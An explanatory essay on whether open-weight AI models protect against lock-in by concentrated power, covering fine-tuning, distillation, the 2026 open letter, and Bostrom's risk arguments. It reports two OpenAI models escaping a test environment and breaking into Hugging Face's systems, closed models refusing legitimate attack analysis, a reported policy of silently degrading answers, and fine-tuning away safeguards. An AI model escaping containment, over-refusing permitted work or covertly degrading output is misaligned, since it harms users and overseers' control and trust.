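# Open weights as a hedge against lock-in by concentrated AI power

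## What open weights, lock-in and option value mean

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone with enough computing power can download, run and change it. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. A closed model, such as Claude or the main models behind ChatGPT, stays on machines that its developer controls, and everyone else sends it requests over the internet, usually for a fee. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies. People who fear that a few companies or governments will hold all the advanced AI tend to value that permanence, while those who fear what strangers might do with advanced AI tend to object to it.

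### Weights, training and use

A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The model's architecture is the layout of the calculation, and its weights are the numbers the calculation needs to make a prediction. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, describes weights as learned parameters laid over the architecture to turn an input into an output.

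Training sets the values of a model's weights. A computer gives the network a stretch of text, has it guess the next word, checks the guess against the real word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the guess better. It repeats this an enormous number of times. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) describes training GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in this way on 40 gigabytes of internet text. Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the size of its files at 1.56 terabytes, small enough to fit on a desktop hard drive.

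Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and occupies a data centre for weeks or months, but copying the resulting weights takes only a large download. Publishing the weights therefore gives others the product of that spending, though not the means to run the model. Running a finished model to get answers or actions from it is called inference. It uses chips and electricity every time but does not change the weights.

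Fine-tuning alters a model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can change the model's behaviour a great deal for a small part of the original training cost. OpenAI suggested fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon customer reviews so that a user could generate a review with a given star rating for a given kind of product. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies later used the same technique to train GPT-2 on four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and, OpenAI reported, showed that the resulting models could write propaganda for each. Developers also use fine-tuning to make their models refuse dangerous requests, and someone who holds the weights can use it again to weaken or remove those refusals.

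Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. A developer asks a strong model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains a cheaper model to imitate them. The developer needs only the answers, not the strong model's weights, so a company can distil a rival's closed model through the rival's paid service unless the rival notices and cuts it off. Anthropic, which sells closed models, wants industrial-scale distillation stopped. Distillation is one way capabilities spread beyond closed models, so any estimate of how long a capability will stay exclusive to them has to take it into account.

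### What a download allows and a subscription does not

CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that users of a closed model cannot move its weights to other machines, and that the developer forbids, mediates or oversees any attempt to alter how the model works. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but they run it on their own computers and can decline a job. Subscribers get outputs, and the developer can change the price, the list of forbidden uses, the countries it serves and the version of the model on offer.

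Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on a computer with no internet connection, which suits a clinic that doesn't want patient records leaving the building. They can fine-tune it without the developer's permission and examine its internal calculations while it runs. They can keep one version unchanged for ten years, even after the developer has stopped supporting it, so that a scientist can repeat an old experiment exactly. They can sell access to others. They can also remove the safeguards, probably without the developer finding out.

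Kimi K3's first fortnight shows the difference. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot unveiled the model on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. At that point K3 was in effect a closed model, and new subscribers could not get access. On 27 July Moonshot published the weights, under a licence with some conditions for large hosting businesses. Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through a single marketplace, most of them at Moonshot's own price. The model is too large for nearly all of its users to run at home, so most still rent it, but they can now choose between providers.

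### Open weights and open source

"Open source" is a stricter standard, although politicians, executives and journalists often use the term for any model that people can download. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an AI system is open source only if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The developer must also supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold training data that it cannot share, provided that it describes the data fully.

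Hardly any prominent model meets this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data information that the definition requires. Licences are another obstacle. CSET argues that Meta's Llama 2 should not be called open source because its licence departs from the accepted criteria. Moonshot avoids the problem by describing K3 only as "open weight". In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) listed EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo among the fully open models, and placed Nvidia's Nemotron models somewhere between fully open and open-weight because Nvidia releases much of the data behind them but not all.

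Having the weights alone preserves the choice to use and adapt a model more or less indefinitely. Making its successor is much harder without the code and the data recipe, so a country or company that relies on other people's open weights still has to wait for someone to publish the next set.

### Two senses of lock-in

Vendor lock-in is the difficulty and expense of changing supplier. Suppose a hospital group has spent two years building its discharge letters around one company's closed model. Its staff have written hundreds of instructions to suit that model's quirks, and its lawyers have approved the company's handling of patient data. Then the company doubles the price or withdraws the version the group tested. Moving to a competitor might take a year and several million pounds. The group could still move, though, and if enough customers were stuck in the same way, a competition authority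 could step in.

Lock-in, when the term is used on its own, is a state in which a society can no longer change who holds power or how they use it. Imagine a president who hands policing, surveillance and much of the army to AI systems that take orders only from the presidential office. Rulers have always depended on large numbers of people to carry out their instructions, and those people could refuse, leak or go on strike. If the AI systems don't refuse, a president who cancels an election may find nobody in a position to object. Citizens can't buy their way out, and courts and regulators no longer have the power to help them.

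Commercial lock-in and entrenched political power can each exist without the other. Voters can still remove their government in a country where every firm is stuck with its AI supplier, and a dictatorship can choose among a dozen competing suppliers. The two can also occur together, as when a defence ministry cannot switch suppliers and the supplier's commercial hold starts to look like political power.

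Public arguments often fail to distinguish the two kinds of lock-in. The July 2026 open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft organised, recommends open weights in one paragraph as a way to stop the gains of AI being "concentrated in a few hands", and in the next promises customers that they will not be "locked into a single provider". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a 2024 blog post quoted by Fortune (2025) that open source would give more people access to AI's benefits and keep power from gathering in a small number of companies. He did not separate power over a market from power over a society, and the difference is easy to miss because the word "power" covers both. But evidence that open weights limit one kind of power is poor evidence that they limit the other. The fact that seven companies host K3 is a good sign for a buyer worried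 about vendor lock-in, but we can infer very little from it about whether citizens could remove a ruler.

### Option value, and why both sides claim it

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice available until more is known. Suppose a couple buy a house with an old oak beside it. They suspect that its roots are damaging the foundations, but a surveyor can't come until spring. If they fell the tree now and the survey finds the roots harmless, they can't replace it in their lifetimes. If they wait, they can still fell it after the survey. Waiting is therefore worth something even if they think the tree will probably have to go. How much it is worth depends on whether the survey is likely to settle the matter and whether they would act on a bad result, since an option they would never use has no value.

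A hedge is a step that has drawbacks now but helps if a feared outcome starts to happen. For example, a wood stove in a house with electric heating is a hedge against power cuts. It takes up room and needs sweeping every year, and most winters it isn't needed. Open weights would be a hedge in this sense if they had drawbacks for society in ordinary times but helped it when a company or government tried to close off its choices.

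The oak is an easy case because felling it is the only choice that can't be undone. If there had been a fair chance that a January storm would bring the tree down on the bedroom, waiting could also have led to a permanent loss, and the couple would have had to compare the two losses. The formal theory of option value deals with such comparisons.

Both sides of the dispute over open weights say they are the ones keeping options open. Critics of release point out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. CSET states this directly, and Microsoft and its co-signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after release. The critics argue that if access stays revocable, society can decide later, when it knows more about what the model can do. Supporters agree that release is irreversible but see that as an advantage. They argue that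 an option only a developer or a government can exercise belongs to that developer or government, which may one day use it to shut everybody else out, and that nobody can do this once access is irrevocable. The critics want to preserve the choice to restrict a capability, while the supporters want to preserve the choice to use one without permission, and it is hard to see how a single model's weights could secure both.

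### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

The argument took its modern form in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that is weak by today's standards. OpenAI released a much smaller version but withheld the full weights, citing the risk of fake news articles, impersonation and spam. It knew that other researchers could reproduce its work, but said that holding back would give the field more time to discuss the consequences. In May it put option value into practice by adopting what it called staged release, publishing larger versions step by step and assessing the effects after each. By November others had released bigger models, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a Cornell survey, people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next size down (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). OpenAI then published the full weights. Dario Amodei, now the chief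 executive of Anthropic, co-wrote the February announcement.

Meta brought much stronger models into the dispute when it released LLaMA in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was divided over opening Llama 2. Advocates thought that openness would improve the model faster and more cheaply and help Meta catch up with its rivals. Doubters asked how Meta would charge for something it had given away, and what would happen legally if somebody used the model for hacking. Meta went ahead, and Zuckerberg later defended openness as a principle, though he also said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in capabilities might make release unsafe.

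After that the centre of activity moved to China. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, describes it as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Nine of the ten models on Lambert's timeline from R1 to August 2026 are Chinese, and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss. In July 2026, Kimi K3 came close enough to the best American models to alarm Silicon Valley. It also prompted the industry's open letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei said he had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and Anthropic instead asked for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

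According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it. In August, Meta returned to open releases with Muse Glimmer. Open-weight models have stayed close behind the best closed ones. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best proprietary models and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind.

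## The case that open weights keep power dispersed

Supporters of open weights tend to worry less about what AI can do than about who decides what it does. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) write in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come "from the people who control it". A 2024 essay from Chatham House, the London international-affairs institute, calls concentrated power "a fundamental AI risk" and treats decentralising AI as a policy goal comparable to antitrust. At its strongest, the claim is that while many people hold capable weights, no company or government can monopolise advanced AI, so none can use a monopoly to make everyone else obey.

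Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, made the fullest early case. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models. Howard took seriously the possibility that AI would become the most powerful technology in history, and thought that if it didn't, licensing would do harm that "we can live with". He argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model incapable of harm, just as nobody can make a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow them only a narrow service. People inside the company can still fine-tune the whole model, study it and use it to build a better one, so their lead over everyone else grows.

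Howard also thought that nobody could contain the weights for long. He argued that models could still be monopolised because they would leak to the wrong people. Criminals would steal them, big companies would spend about $100 million training their own, and ambitious people would take jobs wherever the models were. Law-abiding people without that kind of money would have no access. Publishing the weights would give them the same models that criminals would get anyway.

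Supporters rely on four mechanisms to get from published weights to dispersed power. Some of them protect customers much better than they protect citizens.

### A right to leave

Suppose a hospital group pays a closed supplier £2 million a year. An open-weight model would do the job equally well for £1.2 million a year in hosting, plus a one-off £600,000 to switch. Over three years, staying costs £6 million and leaving costs £4.2 million. To make staying as cheap as leaving, the supplier would have to cut its price to £1.4 million a year. If the closed model is better, and the group values the difference at £300,000 a year, the supplier can charge up to £1.7 million.

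The group doesn't have to leave for this to work, so long as the supplier believes it could. The same limit applies to demands other than money, such as a right to keep patient data. Replit sells coding tools built on other companies' models. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

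Mark Zuckerberg's essay of July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, is largely an argument for being free to leave a supplier. He complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed platform again. He added that Meta, unlike the closed developers, didn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away wouldn't undercut its revenue. A year later, in a letter on "personal superintelligence", he wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Meta's customers could keep the models they had already downloaded, but whether they got better ones from Meta depended on Zuckerberg, who controls most of the company's shareholder votes.

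The right to leave a supplier limits political power only indirectly. If a government can run its benefits system on just one company's model, the company can ask for favourable laws as well as money, and an alternative supplier takes away that leverage. The right doesn't help citizens whose government runs its own models, because they have no supplier to leave. According to Chatham House's essay, "market competition will also mean democratization" in AI services, but competition among sellers of surveillance software would mainly lower the price the secret police pay for it.

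### Copies that nobody can switch off

Whoever controls a closed model can shut it down, and a government can pressure them to do so. In the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, American export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, and the government had to deal with only that one company.

Switching off an open-weight model would take much longer. Soon after a release, hosting companies, universities and hobbyists in many countries have copies of the weights. A government can order the developer to take down the download page and large domestic hosts to delete their copies. It then has to look for private copies and persuade foreign governments to search in their own countries. If it misses a copy, whoever has it can make more.

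The United States tried something similar with encryption in the 1990s. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) describes how officials put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed the source code of one encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back. The code was hard to suppress, but the protesters also had independent courts. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what copies can do in a country that has lost such courts.

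Of the four mechanisms, this one is the most directly relevant to lock-in because it works against states as well as companies. It protects the files much better than it protects the ability to use them, since running a large model takes a lot of chips, which are harder to hide than a hard drive.

### Inspection by outsiders

Someone who has a model's weights can test it without an account that the developer could close. Suppose a university team finds that a model slants its answers about one politician, and publishes the test along with the exact version of the model. Newspapers, regulators and anyone else with those weights can repeat the test, even if the developer later quietly changes the model.

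This matters for power because the developer of a secret model knows things about it that nobody else does, including the governments that are supposed to regulate it. Howard warned that a company whose model stood between people and their information could "shape what people believe". Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, gave a more recent example in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Under an Anthropic policy he described, Claude's answers could silently get worse when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski objected less to the decision itself than to the fact that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

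Inspection is also the main theme of Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023). Its 1,821 signatories included the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier, ministers from France and Taiwan, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta. They admitted that people could abuse open models, but held that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power "in ways that hurt competition and innovation", which is again a worry about markets. They did not claim to agree on how developers should release models, so the statement is good evidence of wide support for openness in general, but not for releasing any particular model.

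Weights are much harder to inspect than ordinary source code. They have no explanatory comments, and without the training data an inspector can't easily tell why a model behaves as it does. Studying an open model also doesn't reveal what is inside a closed model that a police force has bought. But outsiders can use open models to develop methods, such as ways to find hidden instructions or loyalties, that auditors could use on closed models if a law gave them access.

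### A fallback for people who have been shut out

The right to leave a supplier helps customers the supplier wants to keep, but not people whom a supplier or government has refused access. Open weights give these people a frontier model that is some months old instead of none at all. This also weakens the threat of exclusion, since a company or government gains little by threatening to withhold a model from someone who has a decent substitute.

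In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts most of the world's open models. Its staff wanted AI help to work out how the break-in happened. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that they first tried Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. They then got useful answers from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in a compressed version made by Nvidia. This is only one case, and Hugging Face has an interest in telling it, but it shows how open weights can give users an alternative when closed models refuse. It also shows that an American company's fallback can depend on a Chinese developer's willingness to publish its models.

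Universities are a slower-moving example. Konwinski points out that they produced many of the discoveries behind modern AI but can now hardly get access to the best systems built on them. He calls this a "permissioned frontier", where researchers have to join one of a few private companies to do leading work. He proposes a research commons with its own large computers, paid for by public money, philanthropy and companies, and says explicitly that the answer is not openness at all costs. He seems to think that falling back on old weights would keep researchers busy without letting them catch up.

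### Whether restriction itself concentrates power

The four mechanisms concern what open weights do for the people who hold them, but supporters also argue that stopping publication would create risks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits how many actors can get powerful AI, including development licences and bans on open weights. They argue that such a policy would leave fewer models on the market, so more hospitals, banks and ministries would rely on the same one. A flaw in that model would then affect them all, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. Only the few licensed companies would have the deep access that safety research needs. And if one of their models leaked, society would have put most of its effort into keeping the model secret and little into preparing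 for a leak.

Their 2026 essay adds that restrictions tend to grow. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent and that open models trail closed ones by a few months at most, so a government determined to stop the spread would have to extend its restrictions from chips to open weights, then to paid access, and then to what researchers may publish. They ask people who favour restriction where they would stop. The question is fair, but if restrictions grew this readily, the encryption controls should have gone further than they did.

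Howard went further and suggested that licensing might be impossible to undo. He wrote that a licensing board with the final say over who builds the most powerful technology could itself be the most powerful group on Earth, and that the companies it oversaw would try to capture it. He compared bad regulation with leaded petrol, which lasted for decades because it was profitable. But governments eventually got rid of leaded petrol, and the United States dropped its encryption controls. Licensing would be different only if it gave the licensed companies the means to resist repeal, and neither precedent is evidence that it would.

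He also wanted society to "preserve optionality" by waiting until it knew more, and thought there was plenty of time. He cited an estimate, which now looks too low, that transformative AI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043.

Howard and Narayanan and Kapoor reach similar policies from nearly opposite premises. Howard fears a monopoly most if AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain a normal technology, and concede that if they are wrong, open releases could help to unleash a superintelligence that nobody controls. They therefore recommend promoting open models cautiously and being ready to change course, but a change of course would only affect later releases. People who combine the two arguments, taking the stakes from Howard and the reassurance from Narayanan and Kapoor, rely on premises that conflict.

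Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, tries to take both dangers seriously. He calls his programme d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and the d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. In his 2023 essay, as Unchained quotes it, he objected to plans that hand a few people "extreme and opaque power" and rely on their good judgement. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 351*, reported on nine polls that Buterin had run on Twitter. In every one, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in highly advanced AI to letting a single group monopolise it. Twitter polls are unscientific, as Clark noted, and a preference for delay isn't the same as support for openness.

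Buterin (2025), in the follow-up *d/acc: one year later*, favoured technologies that disperse power and wanted a society's defences to look more like democratic Switzerland than like feudal lords in castles. But he did not argue for unrestricted release. "We also have to slow down the bad," he wrote in the essay, as quoted by Bitcoinist. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025) lists his two main proposals as legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI, and a mechanism built into industrial hardware that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% in a "soft pause". Someone would have to control that mechanism, so Buterin evidently accepts some central control when the danger is great enough.

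In a later essay, *Balance of Power*, he moved towards compulsion. Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* reports that he argued economies of scale now outweigh the forces that used to limit large organisations, and that he proposed mandatory diffusion of technology and adversarial interoperability (connecting a product to a dominant platform without its owner's consent). ForkLog reported his advice that every serious project should plan how to keep power from concentrating inside it, as well as how to fund itself. Few open-weight developers could show such a plan, since the firm behind a model usually decides alone whether there will be another.

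### The letter of July 2026

By July 2026 the argument had become a subject of lobbying. Forlini wrote that the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect the American lead. On 24 July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to oppose a ban and share the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Fortune's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) described the letter as an appeal to keep the United States ahead in technology.

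The letter began with 25 signatories. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab that had not. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and the list on Microsoft's site later reached about 270.

The letter has ten paragraphs, and most of them concern business. The signatories argue that open weights let small firms build on advanced models without training one. They say competition lowers prices, customers keep control of their data and can change supplier, and defenders get models as good as the attackers'. They ask the government for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and ask it not to impose "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a legitimate technique, which surprised Willison.

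Very little of the letter is about lock-in in the political sense. The signatories warn that a few closed models create "single points of failure" and leave critical technology "in the hands of a few providers", and they ask to keep "the frontier plural". But the letter never uses the word "power" or mentions courts, elections or the police. "Sovereignty" and "sovereign" appear several times, but mostly mean that an organisation or a country controls the technology it uses. The letter mentions the permanence of copies only as a risk, although that is the mechanism that would trouble a would-be dictator most. The signatories may have avoided the political argument out of tact, since they wanted to persuade a government, and few governments want to hear that a technology would be useful against them. The letter therefore supports a claim about vendor lock-in and competition, but the case for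 open weights as a protection against tyranny comes from Howard and Buterin.

### What the signatories stand to gain

Forlini did not believe the appeals to principle. She wrote that everyone weighing in on the ban had a business interest in preventing it, and the signatures largely support her claim.

| Kind of signatory | Examples | What they gain from open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and server makers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell | Whoever runs a copy needs hardware |
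| Cloud and hosting companies | Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave, Together AI | They can rent out a model that someone else paid to train |
| Application companies | Replit, Perplexity, Box, ServiceNow | Cheaper models and a better bargaining position |
| Open-weight developers | Meta, Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI | Restrictions could stop them publishing their models |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Lower costs for the start-ups they own part of |
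| Non-profits | The Linux Foundation, EleutherAI | Little directly, though openness is their mission |

Another reason for Nvidia is that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its big customers, are trying to depend on it less, partly by designing their own chips, so Huang would like many other buyers. OpenAI's position is harder to explain, because cheap open models undercut its products. Forlini suggests that it feared the government would decide which models companies may offer. OpenAI had just had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, a few weeks after Anthropic had to withdraw its own models.

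These commercial interests don't show that the signatories are wrong. The result of the hospital group's arithmetic doesn't depend on who does it. People with no chips to sell had also been making the argument for years, including many of the academics and campaigners who signed Mozilla's statement. And if a commercial interest were enough to dismiss an argument, we would also have to dismiss Anthropic's reply to the letter, since Anthropic sells closed models.

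The signatories' self-interest matters where they ask readers to take a claim on trust. For example, they assert that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety" but offer little evidence beyond a comparison with open-source software. They also want more competition among model developers and wider access to computing power, but they propose no limit on how much computing power one company may own. Self-interest may also explain this omission, since several of the signatories own a great deal of computing power.

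## The case that releasing weights removes the option to restrict

Critics of open release can accept that concentrated power is dangerous. They argue that some capabilities may be too dangerous for everyone to have, that nobody yet knows which ones, and that publishing a model's weights removes the option to restrict it once people find out. The most general version of the argument comes from a 2019 paper that is only partly about AI.

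### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a huge urn. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom puts down to luck.

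Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have them. In the imagined history, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept the easy method secret for long, because others would have found it too. A government could close the physics departments, but it could not confiscate all the glass, metal and batteries. Some people would want to destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity, and Bostrom thinks it plausible that hundreds would do it.

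Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three parts. States can't watch people closely enough to prevent every serious crime. No world body can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

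Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | His example | How devastation comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, and a few want to |
| Type-2a | Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking before they are attacked |
| Type-2b | Worse global warming | Very many people each gain by doing slight damage |
| Type-0 | Surprising strangelets (a physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter) | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people cause a disaster by accident |

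Open weights matter most for what Bostrom calls "easy nukes", technologies that make mass destruction easy, because publication increases the number of people who have a capability. The more harm a technology can do, the less easy it has to be to threaten civilisation. Bostrom thinks civilisation might well survive a bomb that took five semi-skilled people a year to build, but probably not a germ that took the same effort and could kill billions from a single release.

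He considers four remedies: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He thinks stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, though it can make sense to delay a dangerous line of work and speed up a protective one. To work, a change in motives would have to reach almost everybody. By his rough estimate, halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the easy-nukes type of risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows, even to within a factor of a hundred, how few people it would take to cause such a disaster. He therefore puts most weight on policing and governance.

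He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA as a service instead of letting anybody buy a DNA synthesis machine. A closed AI model works in much the same way. Unpublished weights are like enriched uranium, which is expensive to produce and held by few people. Once published, they are more like the glass and batteries, though users still need chips to run them.

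### What happens when everyone has access

Suppose that N people can use a model and that each has a probability p of causing a catastrophe with it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1−(1−p)^N. If p is 1 in 100,000, that chance is about 10% with 10,000 users, about 63% with 100,000, and nearly 100% with a million. These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured p for any real model. But the calculation shows how a release could be dangerous even if almost every user is harmless.

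The developer of a closed model can lower p by refusing requests and monitoring accounts. It can also lower N by closing accounts, or bring N to zero by withdrawing the model. Once the weights are released, society has to rely on defences outside the model, such as vaccines, software patches and the police.

Real users are not independent, however, because they would all be taking advice from the same model and running into the same obstacles. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model's instructions for a weapon work for nobody, and a 10% chance that they work, in which case each of the 100,000 users has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The average risk per user is still 1 in 100,000, but the overall chance of catastrophe falls from 63% to about 10%. A 10% chance would still be intolerable, but the difference shows that even a good estimate of the average risk per user isn't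 enough to calculate the overall risk.

Users aren't equally capable either. Perhaps ten of the 100,000 have both the skill and the wish, with a 1 in 10 chance each, and the rest pose no risk. The average risk per user is again the same, and the total risk hardly changes, at 65%. But the police can watch ten people far more easily than 100,000, if they know which ten. A million more harmless users would not increase the risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore proposes classifying the people who might misuse a model before its developer releases it.

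### What nobody can test on release day

A developer deciding whether to publish has to estimate p for a model that strangers will keep improving for years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this problem capability overhang, meaning that later improvements can take a model well beyond what the first safety tests showed. For example, Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, when no company had yet launched a model that reasons at length before answering. By February 2025, researchers had published about a thousand worked solutions that could teach an ordinary model to do this cheaply, and anyone who had kept the Llama weights could try it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that reasoning models have more room for such gains, because users can often improve the results by using more computing power on each answer.

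Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to anticipate this by fine-tuning the model to be as dangerous as it could make it and measuring the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) concludes that the release added little risk, but notes that the tests may have missed the model's maximum capability because OpenAI's training sets were limited in size and variety, and because others could train the model further on the documents about weapons that OpenAI had filtered out. The company recommended looking at absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one added little to the last.

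Developers of closed models make the same mistakes, but they can act on what they learn. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers retest a model whenever its training methods, tools or mode of release change materially. With an open-weight model, other people make many of these changes, and the developer may never hear of them. If it does hear of one and a new test goes badly, it can warn people and decline to publish a successor. But it can't roll back all the existing copies, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes.

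*Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against treating the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. This is slightly too strong. The lack of such misuse is some evidence about the models people have had until now, but much weaker evidence about a model with new capabilities.

### Ten developers and one release

If one developer rightly decides not to publish a dangerous model, another may still publish a similar one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, modelled situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. Every member wants what is best for all, but estimates the step's value with some random error. If the step is in fact harmful, and each of N members independently has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them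 takes it is 1−(1−p)^N.

If ten developers can each build a model that nobody should publish, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. This can happen even if none of them is greedy or careless and the group's average judgement is excellent, because the most optimistic member decides the outcome. Thomas Austin made a decision of this kind in 1859, when he released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia. Many other people could have done so and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

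Bostrom and his co-authors propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They could share their evidence, demand a bigger margin of safety as the group grows, or take a vote and abide by it. In the example, a majority would approve the release only if at least six of the ten developers were wrong at once, which has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of happening.

This result also depends on independent errors. AI developers read the same research and use similar tests, so they could all miss the same danger. If they always erred together, the chance of a bad release would be 10% with or without a vote. Commercial pressure, by contrast, makes a bad release more likely, since a developer who expects to gain from publishing may be more inclined to think it safe. A vote also binds only those who accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone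 deferred to national law, the country that viewed an action most favourably would probably allow it.

The curse can also work in reverse. If any one member can block a step, as permanent members of the UN Security Council can, the most pessimistic member decides and the group fails to take some beneficial steps. A release scheme that gave each of several regulators a veto would have this problem.

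An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) also noted that its principle could help groups that are already powerful to coordinate, a worry that has no section of its own in the published paper. If mafia bosses have formed a cartel, the public is better off when each of them is inclined to leave. Frontier developers who agreed not to publish might be preventing a disaster or protecting their prices, and outsiders would have trouble telling which.

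*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* discusses another concession, that the historical record doesn't clearly favour conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. The authors reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. Neither reply is conclusive, but a good average record is weak support for a step whose worst outcome could be far worse than anything in that record.

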